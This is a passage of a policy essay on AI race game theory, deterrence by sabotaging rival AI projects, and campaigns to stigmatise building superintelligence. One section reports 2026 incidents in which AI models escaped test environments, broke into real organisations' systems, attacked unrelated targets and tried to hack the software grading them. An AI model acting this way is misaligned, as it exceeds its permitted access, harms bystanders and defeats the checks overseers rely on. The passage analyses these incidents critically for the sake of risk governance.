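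*The Manhattan Trap* assumes that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as no better than extinction, which would make losing worth 0 in the example. At p = 0.3, the state would still prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, because that comparison hasn't changed. But it would need to be 75% confident that its rival would refrain, instead of 58%, because being the only one to refrain would now be much worse.

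Leaders might also discount a catastrophe that everyone would share. If a leader considers it no worse than losing the race, and so worth 0.5, racing alone at p = 0.3 has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 1.25 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.025. That is slightly more than the payoff from restraint, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also describes the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, because states value relative capability over absolute safety. A state's payoff in this model is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, whereas loss of control lies in the future. The conclusion follows easily only because the payoff leaves out catastrophe altogether. How far real leaders ignore catastrophe has to be judged from what they say and do.

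Some experimental evidence suggests that people in a race respond more to their rival than to the level of risk. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more, but they increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option. Players were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

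Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analysis after the experiment failed to confirm their original hypotheses. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment did not test how people respond to a shared catastrophe. The results are still a reason not to assume that higher estimates of danger automatically produce more caution.

Restraint requires more trust when a race has more than two participants. If five states could build superintelligence and one defector would spoil restraint for the rest, a state would have to be about 87% confident in each of the others to be 58% confident that all four will refrain. This assumes that they decide independently. Competition within an industry can do similar harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that fragmenting an industry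 shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

Companies also have different interests from their governments. Suppose that at p = 0.3 a government values mutual restraint at 1, but its leading AI company values it at only 0.8, because investors have paid for growth that a halt would prevent. If their other payoffs are the same, including 0.875 for racing alone, the company prefers racing alone to mutual restraint. This puts it in a prisoner's dilemma, while the government is in a trust dilemma. A company also has less to lose than a country. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster, and note that restraint would be easier if firms took wider social losses into account. A government can regulate its own companies, but not a foreign rival. Until it does, the rival's intelligence services will see companies still racing in a country that says it wants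 restraint.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that rivals can make a race more dangerous by sharing information. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

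One case in *Racing to the Precipice* has two teams for whom a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, in a race where skill and cutting corners matter about equally. The paper's formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and 67% if both teams know both skill levels. Teams that don't know where they stand cut corners moderately. Once two teams learn that they are almost level, each can see that slightly less safety would win the race, so they undercut each other until there is hardly any safety left.

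All the teams in this model agree on the danger, because they know exactly how safety affects the chance of disaster, but agreement alone doesn't remove the risk. Less hostility lowers it. If each team considers a rival's success half as good as its own, the risk falls from 50% to zero without information and from 67% to about 42% with it. More competitors raise the risk, which reaches 80% for five hostile teams without information.

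The model covers only what happens once restraint has failed, so it leaves out the option that matters most for a taboo, which is for the teams to stop together. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) later qualified the model's result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They point out that rivals who learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less. They find that a race is usually safer when both sides' capabilities are public than when each side knows only its own, except when a small lead makes victory very likely. That exception might well apply to a race to superintelligence.

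Information about whether a rival has stopped is different from information about how capable its AI is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new systems for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. But faster detection doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* describes a temptation to wait until the other side has visibly stopped, which grows stronger as detection gets faster, at least up to a point. Inspectors would almost inevitably learn something about both compliance and capability, so a treaty would be safer if they reported whether each side was complying and revealed as little as possible about its capabilities.

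Safety research can also backfire. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that can either wait until they understand a risky technology better or gamble on deploying a powerful version early. Making the riskiest versions safer reduces the harm from any given decision to deploy, but it also makes states more willing to deploy. If they have so far held back, this greater willingness can cancel the benefit or even increase the overall risk.

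In the worked example, two states that trust each other both refrain from racing at p = 0.3, and the chance of catastrophe is zero. If safety research then reduces p to 0.1, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Both race, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 20%. This result is awkward for supporters of an AI taboo because it applies precisely when states are showing restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours restraint. In their model, firms that keep AI development in step with safety can go on developing AI and earning more from it, so faster safety research makes patience more rewarding. A complete ban offers no such reward, and each advance in safety would give the ban's opponents another argument for lifting it.

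Stafford and colleagues also find that a state slightly behind its rival can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. If the two are bitter enemies and the laggard is nearly as capable as the leader, it will cut corners on safety for a chance of winning. A laggard that is far behind or less hostile tends to wait. Export controls that keep a rival just behind could therefore increase the danger to both countries, even if they preserve the lead.

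### What a taboo would add

The argument so far has depended on p, which nobody can measure and the people building superintelligence have reasons to underestimate. A taboo would give leaders a reason not to race that doesn't depend on p. A leader who thought the danger was tiny would still lose allies, votes or staff by starting a project that most people considered shameful.

In the example, a taboo subtracts an amount t from a state's payoff whenever it races. At p = 0.1, a t of at least 0.125 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, because racing alone no longer has a higher payoff than joint restraint. If t is above 0.25, restraint is better whatever the rival does. At p = 0.3, a t of only 0.1 lowers the confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint from 58% to 25%. If t is 0.3, even a leader who sees no danger in racing alone should refrain. A taboo could therefore solve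 the problem of unequal beliefs even if states still disagree about p.

These figures rest on the assumption that a state is stigmatized for racing even if its rival raced first. The nuclear taboo is stronger against first use than against retaliation, and under an AI taboo, a government that was only responding to someone else's project might similarly be excused. The taboo would then discourage states from starting a race but not from joining one. That could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but each side would still need evidence that the other had stopped. A secret project might also escape much of the stigma, although the people working on it would know they were breaking the taboo.

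The cost also has to be large relative to the prize. If winning is worth 2 and p is 0.1, t would have to be at least 0.8 to make racing alone unattractive. Katzke and Futerman doubt that public promises between states could be strong enough, because no realistic penalty for breaking them would matter much to a state that believed its survival was at stake. The same objection applies to stigma from foreign governments. But a state can build superintelligence only if ministers fund the project and engineers agree to work on it. Each of them has a career, a reputation and the respect of colleagues at stake, and stigma can outweigh those.

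## Restraint through the threat of sabotage

A government that saw nothing wrong with building superintelligence might still hold back if it expected a rival to sabotage the project. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system of restraint based on this expectation. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being struck first.

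MAIM would require less agreement between governments than a taboo would, because a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether the rival kept control of it or lost it. A government that thinks loss of control is unlikely has more reason to fear domination by the rival, so it has a motive for sabotage whatever value it gives to p, the chance of catastrophe in the worked example above.

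### From fear to sabotage

A state that wants to sabotage a rival's AI project first has to find it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that this is quite feasible at present. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, and most laboratories have lax security. The state could then disrupt the project, starting with covert operations that spoil a training run and escalating to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Ideally, a rival that expected this response would not start the project.

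Hendrycks and his co-authors think states would behave roughly like this anyway, and they want to make that behaviour more orderly. Under their proposal, governments would explain in advance which projects they would attack. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without human direction. Governments would also build data centres far from cities, limit how much they harden them against attack, and gradually let in inspectors.

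Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to attack before a rival finishes building superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

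Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it attacks and delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens, Delaney gives a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the whole sequence happens.

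These are one researcher's guesses, but the argument requires all three claims to be true. Even if each were 80% likely, the chance of all three would be only about half. But Delaney counts the second claim as true only if Chinese attacks cause the delay. A threat that worked perfectly would never lead to an attack, so his 25% probably leaves out some cases in which MAIM would succeed.

His first claim also depends on what Chinese leaders believe, and Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks MAIM essentially requires common knowledge, with every major power confident that another takes superintelligence seriously, that it would try to stop a rival, and that the attempt would either succeed or end in total war. MAIM therefore needs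 mutual understanding as much as a taboo does, although the shared belief is about the power of superintelligence and the other side's resolve.

### Knowing when to strike

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two ways spies could misjudge a rival's progress. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than comparable American ones, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

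A government that knew its rival might make the first mistake could decide to attack before the rival did. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They argue that frightened states with poor intelligence about their rivals would attack even without MAIM, and that agreed warnings and inspections would make such attacks less likely. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger. But a government that has publicly promised to strike may feel it must protect its reputation by acting on evidence it would otherwise have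 ignored.

Inspections would help, but it is unclear how MAIM would bring them about. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis, who helped write the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, argues that the plan is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but the threat only works if they can already tell when a rival has crossed the line, which requires inspections.

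Even perfect inspectors would have no clear threshold to watch for, and no single step in automating AI research seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat doesn't need a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. If a developer went too far with AI, mild sabotage could serve as a warning before anything worse happened.

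The comparison is weaker than it looks, because anyone who attacks a power grid knows it is an attack, while a laboratory that automates a little more of its research may see this as ordinary engineering. Abecassis also considers recursion a dangerously late place to draw the line, since it might leave little time to respond, though Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. Abecassis would rather act much earlier, against the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can see, although this would mean giving up more of AI's benefits.

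### Whether the threat is believable

Sabotage might only slow a project down. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy, and they could rebuild data centres or spread the work over many sites. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other constantly, and both kept going, but more slowly.

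Among more drastic options, Delaney mentions nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would damage electronics across the United States and could set AI back by years. But a Chinese government afraid of war would be unlikely to choose this. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. So the attacks a rival would find most credible are also the least likely to stop it.

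A delay could still matter if the aim was to prevent domination. Scher and colleagues estimate that a six-month halt might let the nearest Chinese company catch up with the Americans. A delay would do much less to prevent loss of control, because the danger would return when work resumed. It could even make matters worse, since bitter rivals who are nearly level have more reason to cut corners on safety.

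Rehman and colleagues raise a further problem: a state loses its project whether or not it obeys the threat, so it might as well defy it. In the worked example, at p = 0.1, racing alone is worth 1.125 and mutual restraint is worth 1. If sabotage succeeds with probability s and leaves the racer with 1 − c, where c covers its wasted investment and any further punishment, racing has an expected payoff of (1 − s) × 1.125 + s × (1 − c). When c is zero, this is always more than 1 unless sabotage is certain to succeed. But if sabotage works half the time, a c of 0.125 is enough to remove the incentive to race, and if it works 80% of the time, about 0.03 is enough. The objection therefore holds mainly when sabotage is unreliable or the prize is enormous.

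A saboteur also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Some American proposals would add to their doubts about sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), for example, recommends that the United States commit in advance to specific responses, such as sanctions, if anyone steals its AI models or attacks its AI infrastructure.

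Mowshowitz adds that states have often failed to stop a rival from gaining a dangerous weapon even when the danger was much clearer. North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to prevent it from getting the bomb. He worries most about a case where "the threat is real but not believed", so the leader carries on and the rival attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that gradually harsher sabotage would convince the leader in time. It might, but it would also give the leader time to move its project somewhere safer.

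### Promising not to dominate

The leading state could instead try to make sabotage seem unnecessary by promising not to threaten its rivals' survival. Patell and Guest, in *Demonstrating Restraint*, see two difficulties for the United States. Superintelligence could make the country so powerful that the penalties for breaking the promise no longer mattered. American intentions could also change, because new leaders took office or the old ones found dominance more tempting once they could achieve it.

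Diplomatic assurances alone are weak evidence of good faith, because a state gives up nothing by making them. Spending a lot of money to prove it doesn't solve the problem either. An aggressive state would spend the money too, since it has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack until its superintelligence is ready.

A public promise is more effective if breaking it brings a penalty. In Patell and Guest's basic model, the promise restrains an aggressive state only if the penalty is at least as large as the value of domination. Even then, aggressive and peaceful states make the same promise, so a rival can't tell from it which kind it faces and has to rely on the penalty. Ordinary penalties look too small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

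Patell and Guest see more promise in having a state give up something it can recover only by behaving well. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. But a state with superintelligence might take the chips back by force or no longer need them. It would be most convincing to make domination impossible, for example by building AI that always refuses to help with it. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI refuse reliably, and rivals would also have to be sure that the state wasn't hiding another AI.

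For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike. The consultation requirement would need careful wording, because one earlier bill on war powers applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-run first strike might not involve service members or last that long.

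Patell and Guest conclude that it would be very hard to make a credible commitment to a rival that was sure the United States could dominate it and wanted to. A rival that doubted either point would need much less reassurance. This seems reasonable for a rival that feared domination, but one that mainly feared loss of control over AI would get little comfort from American good intentions, because they wouldn't make the AI any safer.

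Mazarr wants both governments to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make those projects and the rest of society harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over an all-out race. Resilience conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. Mazarr's case rests on the expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, without a moment when one state could suddenly dominate. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts make a gradual transition look less certain than before, though the effects could still be uneven.

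### Whether threats would strengthen a taboo

Deterrence and the nuclear taboo have mostly supported each other because both discourage the first use of nuclear weapons. As long as nobody uses one, the states threatening retaliation don't have to carry it out. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the state enforcing restraint would have to attack first, in peacetime, based on its own estimate of what a rival's researchers were about to achieve.

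Wildeford and Delaney observe that people now regard training an AI as normal and legitimate, and a missile strike on a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments grasp the stakes, and they describe sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Officials may well come to accept their reasoning, but they could adopt a norm that permits attacks on whoever is ahead without believing that nobody should build superintelligence. Hearing that superintelligence justifies bombing a data centre may also lead people to conclude that it is worth having.

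Nuclear proliferation is a discouraging precedent. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, while North Korea, which already has the bomb, is much harder to attack. A government comparing the two might decide to finish its own superintelligence project quickly and in secret. Sabotage could also weaken the stigma against building superintelligence among the people a project depends on. After a Chinese attack on an American laboratory, its engineers would probably feel more patriotic than ashamed, much as the Cuban missile crisis left Soviet officials more eager to arm.

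Threats would fit better with a taboo if the state making them obeyed the same rule. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. An attack would then look more like enforcing a shared standard, especially if both governments had agreed to it beforehand. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a path to such agreements, because states have little reason to accept inspections until they fear what will happen without them.

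A change of leaders would affect these forms of restraint differently. A new president inherits the country's missiles and cyberweapons, so the ability to sabotage a rival would survive, though the rival might doubt the new president's willingness to use it. Promises not to dominate are more fragile because they depend on what the leader wants. An established taboo should last longest because officials, engineers and voters would still hold it, as they held the nuclear taboo under Nixon. But an AI taboo would be new, and a new taboo may be easier to overturn. When Eisenhower's administration took office in 1953, it wanted to destroy the nuclear taboo, which was only a few years old.

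Technical breakthroughs are a greater danger to MAIM. If developers learned to train superintelligence with far fewer chips, or across many small sites, rivals might not find the project or be able to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify. A taboo could still restrain engineers whom no foreign spy had noticed, though more people would have to share it if training took fewer chips. A breakthrough in safety would weaken the taboo more than MAIM. If researchers convincingly showed how to control a superintelligence, the taboo would lose much of its justification, but rivals would still have just as much reason to fear domination and to attack.

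## How scientists, companies and the public could stigmatise building superintelligence

A taboo could restrain engineers even if foreign spies haven't noticed them, but someone must first persuade their colleagues, employer or country that building superintelligence is wrong. In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how this kind of persuasion has spread between states.

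### How a norm spreads

Their model has three stages. First, norm entrepreneurs, people or groups that campaign for a new standard of conduct, try to win over a critical mass of governments. If they reach that tipping point, other governments join quickly, often without much pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate and to belong. In the last stage, people internalise the norm and stop debating it, just as few people now argue about whether women should vote.

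The first stage can be very slow. Campaigners for women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to win over twenty countries, but about 48 more followed in the next twenty years. The ban on anti-personnel landmines spread much faster. About 60 states supported it by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by December, although the United States stayed out. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states. They add that some states are critical because a norm can't achieve its purpose without them.

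The effort against superintelligence is still in the first stage. It has organisations, famous supporters and a clear demand, but neither the United States nor China, whose support is critical, has accepted a ban. The number of countries backing a ban could be a misleading measure of progress. By 2022, 86 countries, well over a third of the world's states, had signed the nuclear ban treaty, but no nuclear power joined them. A superintelligence ban signed by a hundred countries but none of the leading AI developers would probably do no better. However, professions also teach norms to their members, as medical schools teach doctors to put life first. Since few people can build the most advanced AI, a norm could conceivably take hold among them before their governments accepted it.

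Norms also spread more easily when the rule is clear, when breaking it injures innocent people, and when the chain from act to injury is short. Resembling a rule that people already accept helps too. Opponents of female circumcision made little progress until they called it mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women. Superintelligence has no victims yet, and linking a training run to a catastrophe takes several steps of argument, so campaigners have relied heavily on comparisons with nuclear war.

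### What the campaigners ask for

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They could sign it easily because it contained no call for anyone to stop doing anything.

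The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement did call for a ban on a specific act, developing superintelligence, until scientists and the public were satisfied. Hinton and Bengio signed this statement too, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, was another of its more than 800 prominent signatories. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by RUSI in 2026, he asks Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states for a worldwide ban. He recalls that before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and went ahead. He argues that AI scientists can offer no such reassurance. He is right, but they also have no calculation showing that disaster is likely, and they disagree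 about the odds.

Browne's career may persuade people more than his analogy does. Henry Dunant, whose campaign led to the Red Cross, had to convince generals that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning wars. Browne, a former defence secretary, is well placed to make a similar case to defence ministries, that no state gains from a technology nobody can control. Google DeepMind is based in Britain, so a British ban would affect at least one leading developer, though Google could move the work to California.

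Campaigners disagree about how bluntly to speak. Nate Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) argues that modest demands make politicians suspicious. His example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Politicians who heard that AI might kill everyone, but were asked only to require annual reports, could reasonably suspect that the real aim was to protect big companies from competition. Soares and his co-author approached about seven national security professionals to endorse their very blunt book, and five praised it strongly. That is encouraging, but the sample is tiny, and some of his readers replied that treating a disputed claim as obvious puts listeners off.

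### Whether the 2026 incidents could do what Hiroshima did

In 2026 campaigners gained real events to point to. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company searched its own records in response and found that its Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case. In all four, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

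The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and its actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's own poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

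These incidents alarmed some of the people who understood them best. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the OpenAI models as a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the software grading it. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

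Amodei also concedes that the Hugging Face incident is easy to dismiss, because nobody was hurt and little money was lost. It produced nothing like the photographs from Hiroshima. The testers had switched off the models' usual safeguards, and the companies could fix the flaws afterwards. A reasonable reader might conclude that developers need more secure test environments, without asking whether they should stop. People may also get used to such reports if they become frequent and nobody gets hurt.

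Radioactive fallout, which gradually led people to think of the bomb as a poison, may be a closer parallel than Hiroshima. Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked, which made Stalin want one. An AI that breaks out of a test shows mainly that its developers couldn't control it, although an intelligence agency might value its hacking ability. Regular reports of AI systems escaping control might affect public opinion as fallout did, particularly if the systems began to hurt bystanders. The reports would be more convincing if they came from outsiders. METR and the British institute have published some, but the public still depends largely on developers to disclose what happened.

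### Companies that warn and build

By the autumn of 2026, AI developers had become some of the most prominent people warning about AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic called in early June for developers to slow or suspend their work, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in late July that they might need to slow down voluntarily. At about the same time, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government to help "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

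Amodei published his essay four days later. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had then. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps for pacing development, which he said explicitly did not mean halting it. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

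Altman agreed, and said OpenAI would not wait for Congress. OpenAI now writes a safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe, before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly, as Constantin reports in *Sam Altman* (2026). On 30 November, Altman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its next major training run by at least six weeks. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

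Coordinated restraint soon faced an antitrust challenge. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks.

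Huamani notes in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. A stigma might therefore be legally safer than a pact, because each company would respond separately to its own staff, customers and investors. But in a trust dilemma, rivals need to tell each other that they are willing to stop, and the lawsuit gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise against saying so.

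The industry's warnings help a taboo form because a minister can't easily call the fear hysterical when the people who profit from AI say it could kill everyone. The petition also created mutual understanding on a small scale, by letting worried employees at each company see how many of their competitors' staff were worried too. And the companies have begun to make some sacrifices. In late September Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time, after its agents had escaped from a secure test environment again.

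But the companies are promoting a rival norm, under which building very powerful AI is acceptable if the builder is careful. Amodei writes that refusing to build it would deprive humanity of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. A taboo makes no exception for careful people. Nathan Schneider explains why in *A case for AI taboos*, which is about everyday uses such as chatbots. He describes people who know all the dangers of AI and are sure they are too careful to fall for them. He argues that taboos forbid more than the harm itself to allow for poor human judgement. That argument applies at least as well to a laboratory director as to someone who overuses a chatbot.

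Warnings from companies also invite suspicion. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance, who found it strange that so many AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and compared it to a Trojan horse. Soares had predicted roughly this reaction to mild proposals, though Vance might have distrusted the companies whatever they asked for. The industry has probably strengthened the belief that AI is dangerous but weakened the idea that building it is shameful. When responsible companies work towards superintelligence, they may make it look normal, just as American officials feared that "peaceful" nuclear explosions would make the bomb look normal.

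### Stigma against the researchers

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, suggested in 2023 that moral disgust could slow AI more effectively than regulation. He expected job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to turn the public against the whole field. Friends, partners and landlords would then reject AI researchers. Many researchers would leave the field because they are used to high status and have other well-paid options. Investors would avoid AI companies as some already avoid tobacco and weapons.

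One objection is that this anger would be about the wrong thing. People furious about deepfake pornography might get it banned but leave superintelligence research alone. Video games and the internet have also survived much moral condemnation, and AI is far more profitable than most things societies have stigmatised. Miller replies that other stigmatised fields, such as behaviour genetics, promised large benefits too.

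More seriously, the stigma would fall on the people whose warnings make the danger believable. Hinton and Bengio helped create the technology, and Coxon spent three years training models. Most of the 1,000 petitioners presumably still work at the companies. If the public treats them all as villains, they will have less reason to speak up. The field will increasingly consist of people who don't care what others think, as Miller himself believes has happened in other controversial fields.

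The nuclear taboo stigmatised an act, the use of nuclear weapons, and not the physicists who had developed them. Bohr, Szilárd and Oppenheimer all worked on the bomb and became early advocates of controlling it. An AI taboo could work the same way if it condemned starting an unsupervised self-improvement run, or hiding one from inspectors. Researchers could then refuse to take part without disowning their careers. But they could also work with a clear conscience on everything leading up to the forbidden act.

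### Why public worry is not yet a taboo

Public concern about a possible AI catastrophe was already growing before the American and Chinese presidents met in Washington in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

But people can worry about AI without thinking it wrong to build superintelligence. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want it to slow down, as Amodei does, and still look forward to superintelligence. Someone who fears for human survival may have no opinion about what companies should be forbidden to do.

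Schneider adds that a taboo doesn't work unless people face consequences for breaking it, and so far the industry's leaders have faced very few. ABC News reported that Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, attended a state dinner at the White House that September. A senior safety researcher at Anthropic had said publicly that month that there was a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. In most industries, an employee who said that about the company's product would cause a scandal.

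Public support for restraint may also be weaker than it looks. In the 2013 survey experiment on nuclear strikes, many more Americans chose a nuclear strike when told it was twice as likely to work as a conventional one. Support for restraint in AI might similarly fall if people were told that China was ahead or that superintelligence could cure cancer. A good test for a taboo would be to ask whether people would still forbid superintelligence in those circumstances, and whether they would think less of a friend who took a job building it.

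### The argument that there is nothing to ban

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic impact at Stanford, thinks the whole campaign is mistaken. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, he tells Andrea Miotti that "you can't ban something that doesn't exist". He argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, so no test could show when a machine had become superintelligent. He also argues that self-improvement has limits, just as even the fastest browser can't fetch a page before someone asks for it, and that computers have no goals of their own. He finds the Hugging Face incident reassuring because the AI broke out, finished its assigned task and reported its results.

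Governments have banned things that did not yet exist. They outlawed human cloning before anyone had cloned a human, and restricted blinding lasers before armies had adopted them. But they need to be able to describe the forbidden act, and here Kaplan has a point, because superintelligence is much harder to recognise than a cloned baby. A workable ban would have to cover something measurable that comes earlier, such as very large training runs, and would also forbid some harmless projects.

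His other arguments are weaker. Every process has limits, but the browser example doesn't tell us whether the limit for AI lies below human ability or far above it. An AI also doesn't need a will of its own to be dangerous. Anthropic concluded that the models in its own incidents were too willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, so an AI that breaks into another company and then finishes its assignment shouldn't reassure us. Kaplan wrote the day after the news broke, before Amodei and others had described attacks on targets unrelated to the task.

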